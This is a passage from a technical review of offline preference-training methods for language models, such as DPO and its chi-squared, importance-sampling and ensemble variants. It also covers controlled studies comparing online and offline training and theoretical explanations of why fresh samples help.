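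Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy whose responses the dataset represents well. The shortfall in true quality shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many labels would halve it. But the proof for the practical version assumes that the set of possible reward models is convex or behaves as if it were. Convexity roughly means that a blend of two allowed reward models is also allowed, and neural networks don't generally have this property. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct a case without convexity in which the guarantee fails.

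Liu and colleagues tested the method on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The preferred responses stayed notably more likely than under plain DPO. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to DPO's 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so chance could easily produce a four-point gap, and neither result is strong evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in the first series and hardly changed in the second.

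The method also ties the policy to the winners in the dataset, even for pairs in which both responses were poor.

### A steeper penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of drift for this purpose. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples. The response has become 10,000 times as likely, and the labeled data almost certainly contains nothing like it. Yet it adds only $0.01\times\log 10{,}000\approx 0.09$ to the KL divergence, because the logarithm shrinks large ratios.

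They use a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises with the average of the ratio itself:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The same response adds $0.01\times 10{,}000=100$ to this average. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C^{\pi}=100$, that limit is 1 point. A small KL divergence does not guarantee a similar bound.

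The change to DPO takes one line of code. Where DPO uses $\log z$, the logarithm of the probability ratio, the new method uses $z+\log z$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big)\Big]$$

They also clip the difference to a fixed range. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

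If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as before. Under the new penalty, the limit is around 11. In the three-response example, the loss is now 0.46 for the A-heavy policy and 0.49 for the C-heavy one, which is the right order. The problem isn't completely solved, since a policy that gives A a probability of 0.01 and B one in a million would have an even lower loss of 0.33. But if two policies have the same ratio of A to B, the one that gives A more probability now has the lower loss.

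An example from the paper shows what the method can and can't do. For one prompt, the reference model gives a mediocre response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare responses 5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The remaining 40% of the time, it gives a fourth response, also worth 0. Neither rare response appears in the labelled data, and the reward model happens to assign a reward of 1 to the rare response that is worth 0.

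With $\beta=0.1$, the paper's formulas imply that DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 94%. Average true quality falls from 0.30 under the reference model to 0.03. The chi-squared method gives the worthless response 26% and the mediocre one 72%, which raises average true quality to 0.36. A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO from this error, but would also stop it from learning much when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues prove that in cases like this no value of $\beta$ lets DPO balance protection and learning well.

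Neither method finds the excellent response, because it isn't among the labelled responses. Likewise, the guarantee is only that the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and it may do much worse than the best possible one. The guarantee also assumes that the reference model wrote the labelled responses. The best setting of $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer can't observe.

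### Reweighting the old pairs

Instead of changing the penalty, Nguyen and colleagues try to estimate what the DPO loss would be on fresh responses. They use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. Each pair's loss is multiplied by the weight

$$w=\min\big(z_w\,z_l,\ \epsilon\big)$$

A pair counts four times as much if both its responses have become twice as likely, and a quarter as much if both have become half as likely. Without the cap $\epsilon$, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on freshly sampled and labelled pairs, provided that the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. The restraining term in DPO then works like a true KL penalty again, however far the policy has moved.

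The cap is necessary because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens just 2% more likely makes the whole response 52 times as likely. Without the cap, a few such pairs would dominate training, but with it the estimate is no longer exact.

In the C-heavy policy, the pair of A and B has a weight of about 0.00001, so it would have almost no influence on further training. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that the average ratio fell during real training runs, so fewer and fewer pairs still affected the policy. They describe this as a kind of automatic early stopping. It can halt the drift, but it provides no information about C and does not pull the policy back.

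The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a gold reward model judging Reddit summaries. With a very weak penalty, $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its variants peaked after training on 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. The chi-squared method and importance sampling avoided this decline. Importance sampling levelled off at a distance $d$ of about 5.5 and had the highest average win rate over three seeds.

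Like the chi-squared method, this one assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference model. If they came from elsewhere, the weights correct for the wrong source. Most public datasets, including two that the team used for its other tests, violate this assumption.

### Splitting the data among several models

In February 2026, Barla and colleagues published a method that works without information about where the responses came from. This matters because many groups train small models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models. Some of those models are proprietary, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how likely a given response was.

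The method divides the labelled pairs into $L$ separate parts and trains one model on each. To save memory, the models share a common base and differ only in small sets of added parameters. Their loss is DPO's with a positive number $\lambda$ added to the margin:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m+\lambda)\big]$$

The model can then fit a label with a smaller difference between the responses. In the theory, $\lambda$ is larger for pairs with fewer labels.

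When a user sends a prompt, the models combine their probabilities by taking the lowest one for each response. Apart from a correction that puts the models on a common scale, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell}\ \pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

Suppose two models each give A a probability of one half, but the first gives the remaining half to C and the second gives it to D. The lower probability for each response is one half for A and zero for C and D, so the combined policy always answers A. If both models had drifted to C, the minimum would keep C. The method removes errors on which the models disagree, but models with a common base may well make some of the same mistakes.

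The guarantee resembles the one for the chi-squared method but covers only the tabular case, where the prompts and responses form finite lists and the method treats each entry separately. The number of labels needed grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the bound shows that the principle is sound but has no practical use for a language model. No method yet has a comparable guarantee for general models without knowledge of the data's source, which Barla and colleagues list as an open problem.

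The theory also assumes a slow way of generating text. One model generates a complete response, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other models agree. If the response is rejected, the system tries again. In the large experiments, the team instead took the minimum at each token, which is faster but still slower than DPO, and the proof doesn't cover it.

With two or three models in the ensemble, this token-by-token version improved and then levelled off, whereas DPO declined. Larger ensembles did worse in some tests because each model had less data. On AlpacaEval 2, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the combined policy beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the chi-squared method and 69.7% for DPO with imitation. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures compare each method at its best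 point in training, so they don't show how much performance a developer would lose by stopping at the wrong time.

The output is a procedure for sampling from several models, not a single set of parameters. A developer can't easily train it further, so the method suits only the last stage of training.

### How the remedies compare

Each of these teams found that its own method did best overall, as is common when researchers tune their own method and run the others as baselines. The tests by Nguyen and colleagues are still useful because they put three of the remedies beside plain DPO, with an ordinary setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data:

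| Method | Anthropic dialogues, win rate by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| Chi-squared | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Plain DPO did at least as well as the imitation method on all three tests and beat the chi-squared method on two. The imitation result contradicts Liu and colleagues, who had found that the method slightly outperformed DPO. The remedies seem most useful as a safeguard. They help when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long, but they may reduce quality somewhat at moderate settings. A developer with the resources to judge samples from a few stages of a DPO run may get much of the same protection by keeping the model from the best stage.

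These methods can only make the policy avoid C, which is a loss if C is the excellent answer. A developer can't use any of them to find out whether C is good.

Some methods go further and sample from the policy, but without collecting new preference labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one, HyPO, which trains on the old pairs but estimates the KL divergence from fresh, unlabelled responses. In the three-response example, the divergence is 1.04 for the C-heavy policy and 0.70 for the A-heavy one. A penalty on this divergence with a weight above about 0.21 would make the A-heavy policy the better choice. Generating the fresh responses takes compute that purely offline training avoids.

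Another possibility is to bring back the separate preference model and still train offline. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses judged by an explicit preference model, generally beats offline DPO. This advantage could come from the fresh data or from the preference model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found in controlled experiments that the preference model was a key reason. Zhang's offline method trains a preference model first and then uses its predicted probabilities to train the policy. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

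## Controlled comparisons of online and offline training, 2024 and 2025

Offline training is simpler and cheaper than online training, but it may produce a worse model. Since 2024, researchers have measured the difference by training policies with and without fresh samples under similar conditions. Teams at Google DeepMind and Meta found a clear advantage for online training, whereas several other studies found a small one or none. None of these teams bought new human labels during training, so their results concern only the value of sampling from the policy.

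### The same labels, with and without sampling

Many comparisons of online and offline training, such as PPO versus DPO, change several things at once. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used the same loss for both. They chose IPO, the variant of DPO with a fixed target margin, because it works with pairs from any source.

Their 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's conversations on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots. The policies had 770 million parameters. In the offline arm, the policy trained directly on the gold model's labels in batches of 32 pairs. In the online arm, the team first fitted a proxy to the same labels and froze it. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy picked the better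 one, and the policy trained on those pairs.

The online policy therefore trained on new samples without any new labels, so an advantage for online training is less obvious than it would be in a video game, where every new attempt receives a true score.

The team measured quality by having the gold model compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy. On all four tasks, with both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced the better policy. It also reached a higher peak win rate on every task, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a narrower margin for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

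Some of the team's choices favoured the offline arm, which makes this result more convincing. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but used a single setting online, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. They also began by fine-tuning the policy on both responses from every pair, so the offline data resembled the policy's own outputs. However, they compared the arms at equal drift rather than equal computing, and online training used more computing.

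### Five explanations for the gap

The team then tested five possible reasons for the gap. The simplest is coverage, meaning that an online policy sees a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, they saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. When a new policy trained on the pairs in their original order, it followed the online run almost exactly. When the team shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline data, even though it saw the same responses. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

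A hypothetical example suggests why the order matters. Suppose the starting policy gives a plain answer about 90% of the time, a good one about 10%, and an excellent one once in 10,000 tries. In an online run, the early pairs mostly compare plain answers with good ones, and training on them makes good answers common. Better answers then start to appear, and later pairs compare good answers with excellent ones.

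In the shuffled dataset, the first pair might compare two excellent answers from late in the run. Even if training raises the winner's probability tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the policy will still mostly write plain answers. The last pair might compare two plain answers that the policy no longer gives. Much of the training is then on responses unlike those the policy currently writes.

Online training also tends to correct its own mistakes. If an update shifts probability to a response that nobody has judged, the policy soon produces that response and the proxy scores it. Training on a shuffled dataset doesn't provide this check. The winning responses in the original dataset became less likely during training in every arm, most of all offline.

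Performance stayed about the same when the team shuffled the data slightly, and dropped significantly only with heavier shuffling. A slightly shuffled pair comes from a policy a little older or newer than the current one, so the current policy might still give either response. A developer can therefore probably use slightly stale samples without losing much performance.

The team also tested whether offline training did worse because its responses were not good enough. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better, and the original dataset was hard to improve on. This suggests that good responses help little if they differ too much from what the policy currently writes.

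This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses. But the DeepMind test changed quality and distance together, so it doesn't show that quality is unimportant among responses the policy would plausibly give.

The third explanation is that the offline policies ranked responses less accurately than the proxies did. The proxies agreed with the gold model on 70 to 90% of their training pairs, while the offline policies, judged by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But the offline policies' ranking accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the responses they wrote, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite ranking barely half of the old pairs correctly.

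The proxy's accuracy could still help by supplying better labels for the fresh pairs. Zhang's finding that a separate preference model explains much of the advantage of iterative DPO supports this idea. But better labels can't fully explain the DeepMind result, because the proxy had also labelled the shuffled pairs, and offline training on those still fell short.

The team also replaced IPO, which compares two responses, with a loss that imitates the winner of each pair. The gap remained on most tasks but disappeared on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This fits the explanation about order, because imitation makes the winning response more likely whatever its starting probability, while IPO controls only the relative probability of the two responses.

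Finally, the team tested whether the gap disappears in larger models by repeating the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. Larger policies reached higher peaks, but the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly. Shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three tasks in this test. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining gap would eventually close, and leading models in 2026 are far larger than any they trained.

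### Refreshing the samples every few steps

If training on responses from a slightly outdated model does little harm, a developer need not generate new ones after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained one copy of the model and generated responses with another, which they updated with the trained parameters after every $s$ training updates.

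With $s=1$, training is fully online. If the copy that writes the responses never changes, all the responses come from the starting model and training is offline. The team calls anything in between semi-online.

The researchers trained on mathematics problems and ordinary requests from ChatGPT users. A program checked each mathematics answer against the known solution. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to user requests, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The researchers also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt.

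The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 according to two different judges, all in percent.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
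| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Fully online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Fully online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model, but every method that refreshed its samples did considerably better. Refreshing more often helped little. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps was about as good as refreshing at every step. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps came within two points of fully online training under both judges. Refreshing every 5 steps did slightly worse than every 10, so differences of a few points probably reflect chance or training settings.

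This experiment avoids one weakness of the DeepMind comparison. The same program or reward model judged the responses in every arm, so the online policies did not benefit from a model that the offline policy lacked.

In the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues regularly updated the reference model in the online and semi-online arms but kept it fixed in the offline arm. The updates loosened the KL penalty and may explain some of the online and semi-online arms' lead. The AlpacaEval comparison doesn't have this problem, because the reference model stayed fixed in all the chat runs. But those runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes over the same prompts. If the offline arm also reused the same response pairs on every pass, its lower score may be partly due to repetition.

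The small number of prompts also limited how long the team could wait before refreshing the samples. In the chat runs, 32 steps covered every prompt once, and refreshing only every 100 steps made training too unstable.

Semi-online training saves computing time because the copy of the model that writes responses can work ahead. In fully online training, this copy must wait for each update before answering the next 32 prompts. With a refresh every 10 steps, it can answer 320 prompts in parallel, so one slow response delays less of the work. Training still needs the same number of responses, so the saving comes from using the hardware better. The saving depends on the software and grows with $s$. The team expects the approach to suit agents, since the model can keep training while long tasks finish.

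### Answers that drift in length

Online training also made the policy better at exploiting the reward model. Athene-RM-8B tends to favour longer answers, and responses generally grew longer during the online and semi-online chat runs. The team chose the version of each policy with the highest reward after adjusting for length, but didn't change the reward model or add a length penalty. AlpacaEval's win rates also adjust for length, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the 30-point gain over offline DPO. But the judges were also language models, and they may share other preferences with the reward model.

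Training on chat alone also made the model worse at mathematics, so better chat scores don't show that it improved overall. Accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics raised accuracy to 57.3%, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6% as judged by GPT-4o.

An exact answer checker did not prevent problems with length either. Early in the mathematics runs, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones. When the team left the reference model fixed during online training, responses sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. Regularly updating the reference model reduced this risk. In all the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the policy's word choices became much less varied.

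### Studies that find a small gap or none

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for online training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same five datasets. On average across 11 benchmarks, PPO was ahead by only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

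The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The lowest scores came from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which made the model much less safe. Even without them, the range was 4.8 points, about seven times the gap between PPO and DPO.

The average gap is small partly because the benchmarks include tests of factual knowledge, where preference training changed scores by no more than about a point with any dataset. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is closer to what preference training is meant to improve, but that is still far less than the advantage at Meta.

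Many popular datasets also contain labels that look wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the labels on 20 to 30% of pairs conflict with a reward model's scores. The reward model will be wrong about some of these, but an offline developer may well gain more from checking the data than from switching to online training.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the training responses, which came either from a pool of other models or from the model they were about to train. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the model's own responses scored at most 0.9 points higher and in one case 0.6 lower. The differences were larger on individual types of task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own responses scored 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations.

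Li and Khashabi call the model's own responses "on-policy", but the starting model generated all of them before training began, so both arms were offline in Meta's terms. The study therefore shows that a single round of sampling from the starting model brings little overall benefit. It doesn't test whether generating new samples during training would help.

The best source of responses may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) argues that a policy needs different kinds of data at different stages of alignment, and notes that some developers use other models' responses as a warm-up.

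The strongest evidence for offline training comes from *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), which compared seven online methods with three offline ones on a 7-billion-parameter model. The online methods used fresh samples and a reward model fitted to the same labels. The team tuned each method separately, and GPT-5.2 judged the results. Neither approach was consistently better. On Anthropic's dialogues, averaged over three seeds, offline DPO beat the starting model 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for online DPO and 81.6% for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, online DPO led by 0.6 points and the online version of IPO by 2.1.

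GPT-5.2 rated offline DPO above online DPO, but a separate reward model gave online DPO a higher average score on the same dialogues. Online training may have favoured qualities that reward models tend to overrate. Offline DPO also used less compute, at 18.7 GPU-hours compared with 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO.

In a separate test, He and colleagues tracked the win rates of DPO and GRPO as KL divergence increased. DPO's was higher at low divergence but later peaked and fell, while GRPO's was still rising at the end of the run. This partly contradicts DeepMind's finding that online training was generally better at the same divergence.

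Model size can also reverse the result. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, an online method based on GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. At 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO. But on a harder mathematics test, the five methods Li compared at this size were within 0.6 points of one another. The study included no online runs with its larger models, so it can't show whether the advantage continues to grow.

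### What might reconcile the findings

The table compares the main results. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Source of the online arm's responses | Measure | Online minus offline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Current policy | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | +29.9 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Current policy | Math500 | +5.0 |
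| Zhang, clean labels | Latest policy in each of three rounds | Win rate by gold model | +9.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Current policy | Average of 11 benchmarks | +0.7 |
| Li and Khashabi | Starting model only | AlpacaEval 2 | −0.6 to +0.9 |
| He and colleagues, DPO | Current policy | Win rate on dialogues | −2.7 |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | Current policy | GSM8K | +8.9 |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Samples drawn once from the starting model are fresh only at the beginning of training, and they become as stale as any other fixed dataset as the policy changes. The DeepMind and Meta results suggest that most of the benefit comes from drawing new samples during training.

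The length of training probably matters too. A fixed dataset is most useful while the policy is near its starting point, because the dataset's responses still resemble the policy's own. With a short run or a strong KL penalty, offline training may therefore do almost as well as online training or even better, as it did at low divergence in the November 2026 study. The risk that a policy gets worse without fresh samples grows as the run gets longer.

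The settings of the offline arm may matter as much as the source of the samples. The Meta team and Li and Khashabi both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offline on its own responses, but the Meta team raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 26 points and Li and Khashabi by only 3. The prompts, reward models and training lengths all differed, so a gap between online and offline training in one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

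Another difference is the reliability of the model that judges the fresh samples. Zhang tested this in simulation by flipping some of the original labels before fitting the preference model. With clean labels, three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 72.7% to 63.3%, averaged over comparisons with two baselines. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO led by less, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, it fell behind offline DPO, 11.3% to 37.6%.

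In the noisiest case, iterative DPO got worse in every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. The preference model had learned so little from the noisy labels that it often picked the wrong winner among the fresh responses, and each round trained the policy on more of these mistakes. Offline DPO used the noisy labels too, but only on the original responses.

This could explain why online training did better at DeepMind than in the November 2026 study. The DeepMind gold model supplied consistent labels, which a proxy can learn fairly well. Anthropic's human labels are much noisier, so a reward model fitted to them is less reliable, and training directly on the labels may work better at first. At Meta, the judge was either an exact answer checker or a strong reward model from outside the experiment, both of which favour online training. The explanation is plausible, but no team has tested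 it by varying only label quality in these larger experiments.

Developers can also combine data sources. When Li and Khashabi took half of their data from the model's own responses and half from other models, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.2% and 14.2% when it was trained on each source alone. A method from He and colleagues trains on both the old human labels and fresh samples scored with the policy's own implicit reward. It reached a win rate of 87.8% on Anthropic's dialogues, but when the fresh samples were given about three times as much weight, training collapsed and the win rate fell to 2.2%. Each team tested its own method, so other researchers might find smaller gains.

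A better experiment would start every arm from the same model and have the same judge label an equal number of pairs for each. It would refresh the responses at different rates, from every step to never, continue well past the offline peak, and repeat each run with several seeds. Using both clean and noisy reward models would test whether the judge's reliability explains the conflict. To help developers decide how to spend a labelling budget, the experiment would also need an arm in which people label some of the fresh responses.

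## Why fresh samples help: coverage and exploration

In some of the controlled comparisons, online training did better than offline training even though both started from the same labels. This is puzzling because a reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from its training labels and the language model it is built from, and the policy's new responses come without human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites the data processing inequality, a general result which implies that no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it. Fitting a reward model can only lose information about what people want, and sampling from the policy can't restore it.

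They also prove that the extra steps gain nothing under ideal conditions. The derivation of DPO shows that every policy has an implicit reward. Suppose the reward models a developer can train match the implicit rewards of the policies they can train, and suppose training always finds the best solution. Fitting a reward model is then the same problem as fitting a policy with DPO, so reinforcement learning on the fitted reward produces the same policy as DPO, whatever responses the dataset contains.

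If online training is better, at least one of these conditions must fail in practice. The explanations differ mainly in which one fails.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, start from the responses that a dataset represents badly. They assume that the reference model wrote the labelled responses and measure how well these cover a policy by the largest ratio

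$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives a response 3% of the time and the policy gives it 30% of the time, the ratio for that response is 10. An error in scoring that response then matters ten times as much for the policy as it did in the labelled data.

Global coverage means that this ratio stays within a limit $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. One such policy always gives the reference model's least likely response, so every response must have probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ under the reference model. Local coverage sets a limit, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

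Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF with a frozen reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The shortfall from the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective is then at most proportional to

$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}$$

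With a typical error of 0.01 points, a coverage limit of 10 gives a bound of about 0.1 points, while a limit of 1,000 gives a bound of 10 points, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An example adapted from their proof shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C. A and B are equally good, so the best policy leaves them at 50% each. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 points too low for both A and B. Each probability is then multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$ and falls to 45%, and the remaining 10% goes to C. If the implicit reward is 0.1 points too low, C gets 63%. The labels can't reveal the error because they depend only on the difference between A's and B's rewards, which is still correct.

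RLHF avoids this because it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results. C's probability starts at zero, so it stays at zero whatever finite score the reward model gives C. If the reference model instead produced C one time in a million, and the reward model's scores were capped at 1, RLHF with the same small error on A and B would produce C at most 2.4% of the time. The proof for RLHF depends on such a cap. Song and colleagues consider the cap realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

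The bounds are of little use for understanding real language models. Of the $10^{500}$ possible 100-token responses mentioned earlier, the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-500}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{500}$. Local coverage is hardly better in the worst case. A policy can move 0.1% of its probability to such an unlikely response with a KL divergence of only about 1.1, which gives a probability ratio of $10^{497}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local limit can be exponentially large, but assume that it is reasonable. The example is more useful than the bounds because it shows how DPO can move probability to unlabelled responses even when it has learned the labelled ones almost perfectly.

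### Fresh samples without fresh labels

If the main problem is uncontrolled drift, a developer could fix it with HyPO, which measures drift on fresh, unlabelled responses. Song and colleagues introduced HyPO and compared it with DPO.

On Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27, compared with 42.2% and 45 for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. These figures are averages over three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

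PPO's published results on the summarization task were still better than HyPO's, so drift probably accounts for only part of the gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that some offline methods do well without any explicit penalty for leaving the reference model. In its own experiments, online and offline training used the same form of penalty, and online training still performed better.

The coverage theory can also overstate what a dataset must contain, because models generalize from labelled responses to similar ones. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reference model gives each with probability one third. They might be a curt reply, a fairly polite one and a very polite one. Suppose labellers see only the first two and prefer the second. DPO then increases the weight on the second feature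 relative to the first. If the difference between the weights reaches 2, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labelled responses, including the preferred one, have become less likely, and the unlabelled response now has most of the probability. We can't tell from the old labels whether this is the right result, because they are consistent both with people preferring more politeness and with people preferring only moderate politeness, in which case the shift is a mistake.

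### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. A completed Sudoku is easy to check because the rule is short: each row, column and box must contain every digit once. Filling in the grid from left to right is harder, because each digit must leave the rest of the puzzle solvable, and judging that requires considering every possible continuation.

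A language model also writes from left to right. The best probability for its next token depends on the scores of all the responses that could follow, so even a simple reward may require a complicated policy. DPO has to learn this policy directly from the labels. In RLHF, the reward model only has to learn the simple reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to follow it. This second step takes computation but no more labels.

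Reward models are often as large as policies and can represent equally complicated rules, so Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. RLHF then effectively searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. They prove that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if it could be restricted to the smaller set. Under this explanation, online training has no extra information but makes better use of a limited number of labels.

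To test this, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with the same DPO loss and settings in every arm. The offline arm used the human-labelled pairs. For the online arm, the team fitted a reward model to the same pairs, drew 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. GPT-4o compared the final summaries with human-written ones. The win rates, in percent, are averages over three seeds:

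| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on samples from that policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap. At 1.4 billion parameters, a second stage with new samples gave a win rate of 59.3%, compared with 52.2% for a second pass through the old pairs. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling raised win rates by only about half a point, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making the training problem easier to solve without adding new information.

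The separate reward model also learned more from the labels than DPO did. At 1.4 billion parameters, it assigned a likelihood of 0.593 to held-out labels, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.5 for guessing. Removing the reference model from the loss raised DPO's likelihood to 0.567, so the need to spread the reward over individual tokens explains only part of the difference.

### When the advantage should disappear

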